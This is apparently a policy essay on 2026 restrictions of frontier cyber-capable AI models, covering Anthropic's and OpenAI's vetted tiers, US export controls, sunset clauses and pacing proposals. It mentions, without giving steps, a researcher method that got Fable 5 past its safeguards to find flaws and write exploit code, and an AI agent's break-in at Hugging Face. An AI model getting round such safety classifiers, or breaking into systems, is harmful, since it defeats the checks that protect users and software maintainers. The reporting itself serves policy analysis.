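Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the company had announced no plans for a commercial release. Anthropic hoped to offer everyone "Mythos-level" ability once its safeguards were strong enough, but a different model could provide that, and Mythos Preview itself might never go on general sale.

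On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It also said that general release would need robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, calling the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". They must have existed in some form on 2 June, because outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them. Most likely, Anthropic decided during that week that they were good enough. The condition was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but outsiders could not have used it to predict when the limit would end.

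Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from restricting the model to a handful of organizations to releasing a public version in less than three months. It took 63 days. But the public version, Fable 5, withholds the capabilities that had worried Anthropic in April, as reflected in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In its tests, which did not include attempts to get around the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks.

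If the supplier of the clinic's booking program had asked Fable 5 in June to look for flaws in the program's code, and the classifiers had caught the request, Opus 4.8 would have answered. Mythos 5 would have answered the same request from a Glasswing partner. This is a rolling limit, in which the public gets the previous generation on these subjects by design.

Access to the restricted tier widened from about 50 organizations to about 200 in eight weeks. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and people would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means 200,000, the program had reached about 0.1% of them by June. If the number kept quadrupling every eight weeks, the program would reach the rest around March 2027, but two data points are too few to establish a trend, and each new partner has to pass a security check.

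### Eighteen days under export controls

The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, three days after Fable 5 became public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived on 12 June and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

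The law the department relied on allows interim controls on emerging technologies. HEAL Security reported that the department had never used that provision against an AI model already on the market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

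Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a method Amazon researchers had found for getting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order withheld something attackers already had. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with access to those other models could check the claim. It also argued that recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the standard applied to everyone, since no developer can yet prevent every bypass.

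On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. Four days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the length of the standoff at 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department based the decision on its evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that the company says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

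The restriction legally ended in full after 18 days, but some informal government control remained, with no clear end. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. It also promised designated agencies early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing for government research. Some of this continued almost two years of earlier cooperation. Still, a government that already sees such models before release, and has a say over who gets the unrestricted version, has much less need for another formal order.

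### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI instead sells everyone a general model with safeguards on cyber work and offers versions with fewer refusals to people it has checked. This approach began on 5 February, two months before Mythos Preview, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company reasoned that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a maintainer or a thief, and the text alone often can't show which. Under the program (TAC), users could verify their identity to do riskier work, and researchers who needed still more access could ask for an invitation.

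In April OpenAI added tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on who is using a model, how, and with what level of access, as well as on the model. OpenAI therefore wanted clear criteria and automatic identity checks. It didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it hoped to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. An AFP report in The Standard compared this with Anthropic's much shorter list of partners. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them.

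The two approaches differ, but less than the slogan suggests. A small company can apply to OpenAI under published rules instead of hoping for an invitation, and automatic checks can handle far more people than manual selection can. But OpenAI writes the rules and decides who passes, and it first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security firms, organizations and researchers. In the same post, OpenAI said that models trained to be more permissive need more restrictive deployment, and it gave no date or condition for changing that.

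Newer versions followed. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next cyber model on 7 May, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced its full version on 22 June. In August the company split the Daybreak program in two:

- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved defenders the general model without the outer layer of filters.
- **Daybreak Red** gives approved researchers the specially trained cyber models.

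OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. With Blue access, Sol completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI chose the requests and ran the tests itself, but the results fit the complaint, reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), that defenders keep running into refusals.

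The limits then tightened. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). That rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and later to Blue customers.

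OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the short initial customer list to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), access went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of that program.

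In April OpenAI wanted to avoid choosing who could defend themselves, but in November it was choosing among customers it had already approved. The April statement may still have been sincere, since OpenAI had rated its newer models as more dangerous, and verification may not seem enough when one bad customer could do so much harm. But the change suggests that the promise of wide access weakens as models become more capable, which is a small example of the treadmill problem.

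Developers, like defenders, seem to have work to redo for each generation, because their safeguards have had to keep up. In April OpenAI expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for upcoming, more powerful models. In September it reported that it had strengthened them with every launch since February. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, and Astra refused 91.5%.

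### The defender's window

OpenAI argued with increasing urgency over the year that defenders should get access first. In February it predicted that many companies would soon offer capable cyber models, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to have the best tools before then. In August it wrote of "a narrowing window to prepare", and it later titled an essay *The defender's window is closing*.

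That window is the spread time L. Each new restricted model opens another window, so "closing" describes any one model better than the whole sequence. If open-weight models keep arriving four to seven months behind, as AISI's tests suggest, the dates would be as follows.

| Restricted release | Starts (2026) | Window closes after four months | Window closes after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access with GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 5 June | 5 September |
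| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | 14 August | 14 November |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | 7 September | 7 December |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | 10 December | 10 March 2027 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | 5 March 2027 | 5 June 2027 |

At least one window has been open every day since February, even with the shorter lag, because the longest gap between these releases was 95 days, which is less than four months. A company that restricted each model only during its window would therefore have had at least one model restricted the whole time.

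Under the argument from the window, some limits would also have ended by now. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex in June, so the argument would no longer have justified restricting models at that level of skill. It would have stopped justifying limits on GPT-5.4-Cyber between August and mid-November. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, it compared the new model with GPT-5.5-Cyber but said nothing about opening the older one to the public. Instead, it has treated the shrinking window as a reason to bring more approved defenders into the program.

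That choice is reasonable because a company can watch how customers use its own service, and it may not want to help a criminal even if he could get the same help from a model he downloads. But this reason would apply no matter how many open-weight models caught up, so it justifies a lasting limit rather than a head start. The dates are also rough, because AISI measured the lag on general models, and nobody cited here has measured how long it takes to match a model trained specially for cyber work.

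### Has each capability reached the public?

If "permanent" means that the public never gets a particular capability, the record is mixed. Nobody has kept the newest model's general abilities, such as writing, research and ordinary programming, from the public for long. The public waited 264 days for GPT-2 and 63 days for a Mythos-class model, and Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks under the export controls. Less than a month after its August warning about Astra, OpenAI said a safeguarded version would soon be available.

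By contrast, no developer in the table has given the public unrestricted use of the cyber skills it held back in 2026. To the extent that the public has those skills, open-weight developers provided them, about four months after GPT-5.3-Codex and perhaps five months after Mythos Preview.

This is close to what Toner predicted. A limit on one level of capability didn't last, and the developers that imposed it didn't have to lift it. Some of the restrictions also look odd as a result, because a security researcher whom OpenAI turns down can download GLM-5.3 instead. The limit therefore falls mainly on people who prefer to follow the rules or who need the newest capabilities.

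### Has there been a day without a restricted tier?

If "permanent" means that the newest capability is always restricted somewhere, there has been no day since April without such a restriction. OpenAI has run its vetted program continuously since 5 February, and Anthropic has had one since 7 April. OpenAI's program continued during the two weeks of June when nobody could use Mythos 5. OpenAI also released new cyber models every 68 days on average between April and November, and each was the newest restricted model until the next one replaced it.

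The treadmill argument predicts this, but only 212 days separate Mythos Preview from GPT-6 Cyber, and a sincere temporary limit could still be in force in November 2026. If Anthropic had promised to keep Mythos Preview restricted until hospitals had finished patching, and hospitals took the 491 days that an ARPA-H official gave as the health-care average, the limit would have run until August 2027. If the standard were instead the 60 to 90 days that other sectors take to patch, the limit should have ended by early July 2026.

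The seven-month period was also unusual because it began with one of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and it covers only two companies, one government and one field. If jumps of that size become rare, a gap may yet open between limits, as one did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rolling limits did happen during the period, though some people had doubted they would follow from sincere promises. But seven months is too short to show how long the sequence will continue, and it provides very little evidence about biology, where the cycle is slower.

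### Is this only ordinary product tiering?

A less alarming interpretation of the same record is that a vetted cyber tier is a professional product with conditions of sale. Pharmacies sell some medicines only on prescription, and suppliers of laboratory chemicals check who their customers are. People generally don't see these rules as temporary emergency measures, and on this interpretation there is no more reason to expect the cyber tier's restrictions to end.

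A good deal of evidence supports this for OpenAI. The company said in April that broad access to general models could coexist with tighter controls on riskier abilities, which sounds like a lasting arrangement. Approved users of GPT-5.6-Cyber mainly get a model that rarely refuses, rather than simply a better one. In OpenAI's tests, it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up. On ExploitBench, under the standard limit on steps, Sol with Blue access did best.

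This reading fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview altogether and presented that as a response to danger. Mythos 5 costs the same as Fable 5, $10 per million tokens (small pieces of text) read and $50 per million written, and both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview did. A company that used the tier to charge professionals more would presumably price the two models differently. Anthropic could still profit indirectly, because a bank that relies on it for its defenses may buy other things from it.

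Government involvement is the biggest difference from an ordinary product. In June, Anthropic had to wait for the Commerce Department to approve customers for Mythos 5 one group at a time, which a drug company doesn't usually have to do.

People without access don't much care which reading is correct. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that limiting GPT-6 Cyber gives large companies a useful head start, but worries about independent maintainers, who write code those companies depend on and lack corporate security budgets. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites TechCrunch's report that some researchers consider Daybreak Blue too limited to match attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. But the same article quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company now spends significant computing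 on finding and fixing flaws in open-source software for free. Calif's audit of PHP shows that a small project can benefit from a restricted program without having access itself, if someone with access takes an interest in it.

If a tier exists to give defenders a head start, its owner should loosen the rules for a given level of skill soon after an open-weight model reaches that level, whereas the rules for a professional product should stay the same whatever attackers can download. So far OpenAI fits the second pattern better, since nothing in its August or September announcements loosened the rules for the skills that GLM-5.2 had matched in June. But a company can't easily offer an older model's level of help through a newer one. If Sol stopped refusing advanced requests, users would get all of its skill, not just what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. To offer only the older level of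 help, OpenAI would have to keep an older model on sale and remove its refusals, which would be a fairly cheap way to show that the head start was the real purpose.

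## Can a restriction be written so that it ends?

Only one of the nine limits on AI models in the table above, GPT-2's, came with a date, and OpenAI promised only to discuss its policy again by then. A limit could instead include a sunset clause, which ends the limit unless somebody renews it. Legislatures have used these clauses for decades, often for emergency powers that people feared would become permanent.

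### What became of temporary security laws

The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, during an Irish Republican Army bombing campaign. The act gave the police emergency powers that would expire unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament had let a similar law from 1939 lapse in 1953, but it renewed or re-enacted the 1974 powers for 26 years. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* (2000), which both Houses approved, extended them again from 22 March 2000.

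Four months later, a new Terrorism Act ended the yearly renewals by making most of the powers permanent. According to the Home Office's official notes to the law, *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000), the old powers covered terrorism connected with Northern Ireland and some international terrorism, while the new ones covered terrorism of every kind. Parliament still received an annual report on the powers but no longer voted on them each year. The civil liberties group Statewatch, in *UK* (2000), criticized the new law as "not only permanent but also broader". A separate emergency law for Northern Ireland was due for automatic repeal that August. The government had hoped to do without it but decided the time wasn't right and wrote a new set of temporary powers.

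Later British laws look even more like a rolling limit. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* explains that in 2001 Parliament let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, under powers that would expire after 15 months unless the government extended them. In 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted what suspects could do, and in 2011 it replaced those with a milder system. Both detention and control orders ended, but since 2001 ministers have always had some power to restrict suspects without a conviction.

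Parliament often renewed these powers with little scrutiny. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that four people, including the minister who proposed renewal, spoke in the 2003 House of Lords debate on renewing the detention powers. Thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders. A committee spent 32 minutes deciding whether to extend the 2011 system for five years, and one member complained that nobody had told him how well it had worked.

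The best-known American case is Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. It let investigators obtain business records and any other "tangible thing" with an order from a secret court. Congress set it to expire after four years, at the end of 2005, but it lasted more than eighteen. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), written for Congress's research service, lists eight extensions, the shortest of about five weeks.

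The expiry dates did have some effect. In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had used Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. When the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then restored it with new limits. It lapsed again in March 2020 because the House and Senate never passed the same bill, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Lawmakers disagreed about reforms, and Congress never decided that the danger had passed. Investigators could still use the provision in cases that had begun before the deadline. With a similar exception, an expired AI rule would still restrict every model it had already limited.

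Congress has repeatedly extended Section 702, which covers the communications of foreigners abroad. On 30 April 2026, hours before a deadline, it passed a 45-day extension, the second that month, after five-year and 18-month versions had failed (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). In June, CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) described a dispute over what a lapse would change. By November, two senior Democrats were pushing to renew the power before the newly elected Congress took over (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

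### Do sunset clauses work?

Lauenroth (2025) argues in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that laws with expiry dates are better than permanent ones, even when lawmakers keep renewing them. To take away a permanent power that the president wants to keep, Congress must pass a new law and usually needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. A power with an expiry date ends if Congress does nothing, so the president has to make a case for renewing it.

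Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, thinks sunset clauses make matters worse. She argues that doubtful lawmakers accept a harsh law more easily when it is temporary, but the serious review they expect never comes, partly because presidents dominate counterterrorism policy and partly because the threat doesn't fade as the drafters assumed. The 2015 lapse, two years after she wrote, shows that a deadline can force a real review, though Congress had something to review only because secret documents had leaked. Her argument about doubtful lawmakers applies quite directly to AI, because saying a limit will last "only until defenses catch up" makes it easier to accept.

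Sunset clauses have a better record outside security. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in the Israeli parliament expired. But a law can expire while a successor keeps its contents, as happened in Britain. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares the fifty American states and finds that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than any other kind of review.

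Another study of the states associates sunset laws with 27% higher output per person within ten years. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, written by one of the study's two researchers for the Archbridge Institute, summarizes the results. The 27% figure is too large to take at face value, and it shrinks a good deal when the researchers leave out poorly matched states. The timing of the gains is more useful here. They taper off after about five years, probably because the first reviews clear out the weakest programs and the remaining agencies learn how to survive. The researchers conclude that a sunset clause works only if lawmakers must vote to renew and a lapse is a real possibility.

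That condition is hard to meet for limits on AI access, which are more like the security laws than ordinary regulation. An official who lets a limit lapse may be blamed for the next attack, but if the official renews it, few people will blame them for flaws that went unrepaired.

### Four ways to decide when a limit ends

A calendar date is the simplest condition. Whoever imposes the limit picks the date, and nobody has to judge later whether the condition has been met, so a small software company can plan around it. But the date may be wrong. *The Oracle's Gambit* put the best head start for Mythos Preview at 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two. A developer could also restart the limit by making a small change and calling the result a new model. If a real new generation arrives on the day the limit expires, the old model opens to everyone and a separate limit begins for the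 new one.

The limit could instead end when a comparable open-weight model appears, because it would then no longer keep the capability from attackers. An outside evaluator such as AISI would have to decide what counts as comparable, and the choice of test could move the date by months. GLM-5.3 roughly tied Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August, but Lee and Barry's broader index placed it level with models from early 2026. A developer that wanted to keep its limit would prefer the index, while an open-weight rival that wanted to end it could train its model on the benchmark. Whichever test is used, defenders outside the program would get the restricted model only once attackers already had its equivalent, so they would have no head start.

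A limit can be tied to its purpose by ending it at a defensive milestone, such as when maintainers have patched 90% of the serious flaws that the restricted model found. Suppose partners have reported 530 flaws, as in Project Glasswing's early count, and each month they report 100 more while maintainers fix 75. The share fixed climbs toward 75% and never reaches 90%. If the rule counts only the original 530 flaws, maintainers reach 90% in about six and a half months. With an open list, each new model would add flaws, and the limit on the old model would continue into the limit on the new one. A fixed list prevents that, but it gives partners a reason to report more or fewer flaws before the list closes, depending on when they want the limit to end. Software makers and the developer also hold most of the data, so an outside body would need the right to inspect it.

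The last possibility is to widen access automatically on a fixed schedule, for instance to 50 organizations at first, 500 after a month, 5,000 after two months and then everyone. A developer that wants to stop must explain why in public. Each step also gives the developer some experience of misuse before the next. The schedule is most likely to stall at the final step, because "everyone" includes attackers, and three successful steps with vetted customers reveal little about them. If a new generation is released on the day everyone gets the old one, the first 50 organizations get the new one first too, so the same firms stay ahead with every generation unless the order changes.

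The table applies one version of each condition to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted on 7 April 2026.

| End condition | When the limit would end | Newer model under limits by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days pass | 6 July 2026 | Mythos 5 |
| An open-weight model ties it on ExploitBench | Late August 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Access quadruples every eight weeks until it covers 200,000 organizations | About March 2027 | GPT-6 Cyber, unless OpenAI opens it first |
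| Health care's average patching time (491 days) passes | August 2027 | Not yet known |

The dates differ by more than a year, so the choice of condition matters a great deal to anyone waiting for this particular model. It has much less effect on whether at least one model is restricted.

### Two clauses that both work

Suppose a developer gives model A to selected defenders on 1 January, under a clause that opens it to the public after four months and doesn't allow the restriction to be renewed. On 1 March it gives them model B under the same clause. The public gets A on 1 May and B on 1 July, as promised.

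Now suppose the developer releases model C to the same defenders on 1 May, the day the clause on A takes effect. By 1 July, both of the limits due to end would have ended on time, but some limit would have been in force every day since 1 January. Each clause ended the limit on its own model but could not affect the limit on the next one.

The company behind the clinic's booking program is not one of the selected defenders. It can first check its code with A on 1 May, when larger firms already have B and C, and with B on 1 July. It is always four months behind them. If defenders finish their repairs within those four months, this arrangement protects people reasonably well, but it is permanent even though nobody had to argue for making it so.

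Limits that expired after six weeks would have gaps between them, but few defenders could finish their repairs in that time. A clause short enough to prevent continuous restriction would therefore leave many defenders exposed.

### Limits on the practice itself

A legislature could set a maximum delay for any model, say 90 days between the first outside customer and the general public. The public would then never be more than 90 days behind the selected customers, however alarming the newest model seemed, but those customers would still have a lead. Developers could also evade the limit in two ways. A developer could keep a model for its own staff longer before letting in the first customer, which would increase the developer's lead over everyone. To prevent this, the 90 days would have to start with the first internal use, which outsiders can't see without inspectors inside the company.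 A developer could also release the model on time with the sensitive skills blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so the maximum would have to apply to a capability rather than to a product name.

A yearly allowance would go further. Suppose a developer could have models under limits for at most six months in any year. In the example, the limits on A, B and C would use up the allowance by 1 July. C would then open after two months instead of four, and the models of July, September and November would go straight to the public. A developer that expected something dangerous in the autumn would have a reason to release A or B to the public at once and save its allowance. It would have to choose which models need a limit, which it never has to do when each model has its own clause. But if a model like GPT-6 Cyber arrived in November, after the allowance had run out, there would be enormous pressure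 for an exception, which would have the same effect as renewing a limit.

Another approach is to let limits continue only if a body that gains nothing from them agrees. A developer that sells access to the restricted tier would not qualify, and neither would an agency that gets to use restricted models before other people. This is a problem for the US government, because Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to future models while it was getting the June export controls lifted. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, regularly compare what ordinary regulations were supposed to achieve with what they did achieve. Similar reviews of AI limits could check how many serious flaws defenders had fixed because of the head start, and whether attackers had obtained the same capability elsewhere.

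Even a disinterested body would be blamed more for an attack that followed a release than for the harm from a delay, because people would notice the attack more. Lauenroth describes members of Congress as increasingly unwilling to be seen taking risks with national security. It would help if the limit ended unless the body renewed it, and if the body had to publish an estimate of the harm done by waiting. Qualified members would still be hard to find, because many of the people who can judge these models work for the developers or for governments that want access.

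These rules are all easier to apply to a government's own orders than to a company's choices. Nearly all the limits so far were voluntary, and a company can normally decline to sell a product. To end such a limit, a government would have to compel a sale or make some benefit, such as a public contract, depend on wider access. Compelling a sale is itself a form of state control over AI, so it would be a strange remedy for people who worry mainly about that control.

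### Slow the arrival of new generations

If new models came out every six months instead of every two, each four-month limit would end two months before the next model appeared. This explains the interest in "pacing", which usually means slowing the development of frontier models rather than restricting who may use them. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, followed a week later with proposals for pacing in one country.

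The simplest restriction is a temporary pause on improving models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing to serve customers. A longer-lasting version would reserve, for example, 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another rule would let companies use an AI model in their own AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious proposal is a limit on the risk a company may create, as estimated by outside assessors with employee-level access.

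The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with humans losing control of AI systems, and lists misuse only as a further reason for pacing. The best argument for pacing as a response to the treadmill problem is that it lengthens the release interval G for everyone, which gives all defenders more time, including those no developer would select. Pacing might also lengthen the spread time L. The group estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they rely on American models and methods.

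That year is also the main weakness. The group thinks the US could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead, so pacing in one country lasts only until a rival gets close. It is another temporary restriction without a reliable end condition, and it may end abruptly. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns of "overhangs", in which held-back progress arrives suddenly in a society that hasn't adapted. Defenders could then face several generations' worth of new attacks at once.

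Carlsmith also questions whether rivals must race. Suppose each of two countries puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If one is rushing, the other has a reason to rush too. But if one is going slowly, rushing raises the other's risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, so both may prefer to stay slow. This argument depends on catastrophic stakes. A government that worries mainly about hackers breaking into hospitals has much more to gain from having the best model while its rival waits, so the argument is weaker when the reason for pacing is cybercrime.

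Who holds the lead during a slowdown depends on the rule. Under a pause, each company keeps its best unreleased model. The nine-month rule would probably reverse the usual order, because the public could have a model before its developer used it for research. The risk ceiling relies on assessors' judgment, and the AI Futures Project admits that a government could abuse the ceiling to punish a company it dislikes. A fixed share of computing applies to every company equally, which makes favoritism easier to spot.

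A narrower form of pacing would hold back only dangerous capabilities. A work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought suggests that only an international project should train the largest models aimed at automating AI research or producing catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build other advanced models. The limit would apply to stated capabilities instead of whatever is newest, which is better for ordinary users but has no obvious end. Forethought also accepts that outsiders might modify a permitted model until it had the forbidden capabilities. That seems likely for software security, because finding flaws is so close to ordinary programming.

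### Make repair faster

The best argument for shortening repair instead is that it would help even if the treadmill argument is wrong, because quicker testing and installation protect people from old attacks as well as new ones. Commey's formula also suggested that halving the time defenders take does more than doubling the window.

Giving many more defenders early access can shorten the time repairs take and reduce the lead that a few large firms hold, but it also makes leaks more likely. Suppose each organization has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its access or employing someone who misuses it during the early-access period. The chance of at least one leak or misuse is about 5% with 50 organizations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. A program large enough for the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic has in mind would be almost the same as a public release. A developer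 can reduce this risk by running the model itself and sending maintainers only the results, as OpenAI does for some open-source software. But the developer then holds the whole lead, and maintainers depend on its choice of which programs to search.

Public money could pay for the steps that a better model doesn't speed up. Forethought lists grants, prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone makes it) as ways to encourage helpful kinds of AI. A government could promise to buy a system that tests updates safely on hospital equipment, for example, or pay the clinic's supplier to run the booking program as an online service. These measures are slow and expensive, and their benefits are easy to overlook because a hospital that avoids a break-in doesn't make the news. Until they work, the limits continue, and the selected defenders and the developers keep their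 lead.

### Drop the limits and watch for abuse

Saxe would drop access limits. He wants American companies to offer their most capable cyber models widely, watch for abuse and respond quickly, and release stronger open-weight models. He argues that attackers who can modify an open-weight model in private are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams can observe and block them. Limits on closed models would then mostly hinder defenders.

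His other reason is dependence on China. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of AI use in liberal democracies runs on models under indirect Chinese control, and that those models execute commands on the servers that run public services. He thinks that danger dramatically outweighs the help attackers would get from American open weights. The 80% figure is hypothetical, and American open weights would reduce the dependence only if companies chose to use them.

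This is the only one of the three routes that ends access limits directly, and it wouldn't require anyone to decide who counts as a defender. But it would hurt people who are slow to patch. A limit that works protects a firm that needs three months to install patches, because open-weight equivalents take longer than that to arrive. Without the limit, an attacker who got past the monitoring could use each new model against the firm from the first day, and the next model would arrive at about the time the firm finished patching. Dropping the limits would therefore end the overlapping restrictions but leave slow firms exposed to one model after another, unless monitoring stopped nearly all attackers, or developers found and fixed most flaws before shipping their software.

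Monitoring has drawbacks as well. Commey notes that it can expose customers' prompts and the model's answers to the provider, and a bank looking for flaws in its own systems has good reason not to share the results. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model, so the two halves of Saxe's plan offer quite different protection. Saxe wrote on 1 July 2026, before the AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face and the PHP emergency. The PHP flaws caused little confirmed harm, which is consistent with his view that the danger is overstated, but the maintainers had ten weeks to prepare that fix while the public lacked the newest models.

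Developers would keep some lead under Saxe's plan, because their staff use each model before anyone else does. He also argues only about cybersecurity. A provider that spots an intruder can close the account and warn the victim, but closing an account does nothing about a pathogen that someone has already made.
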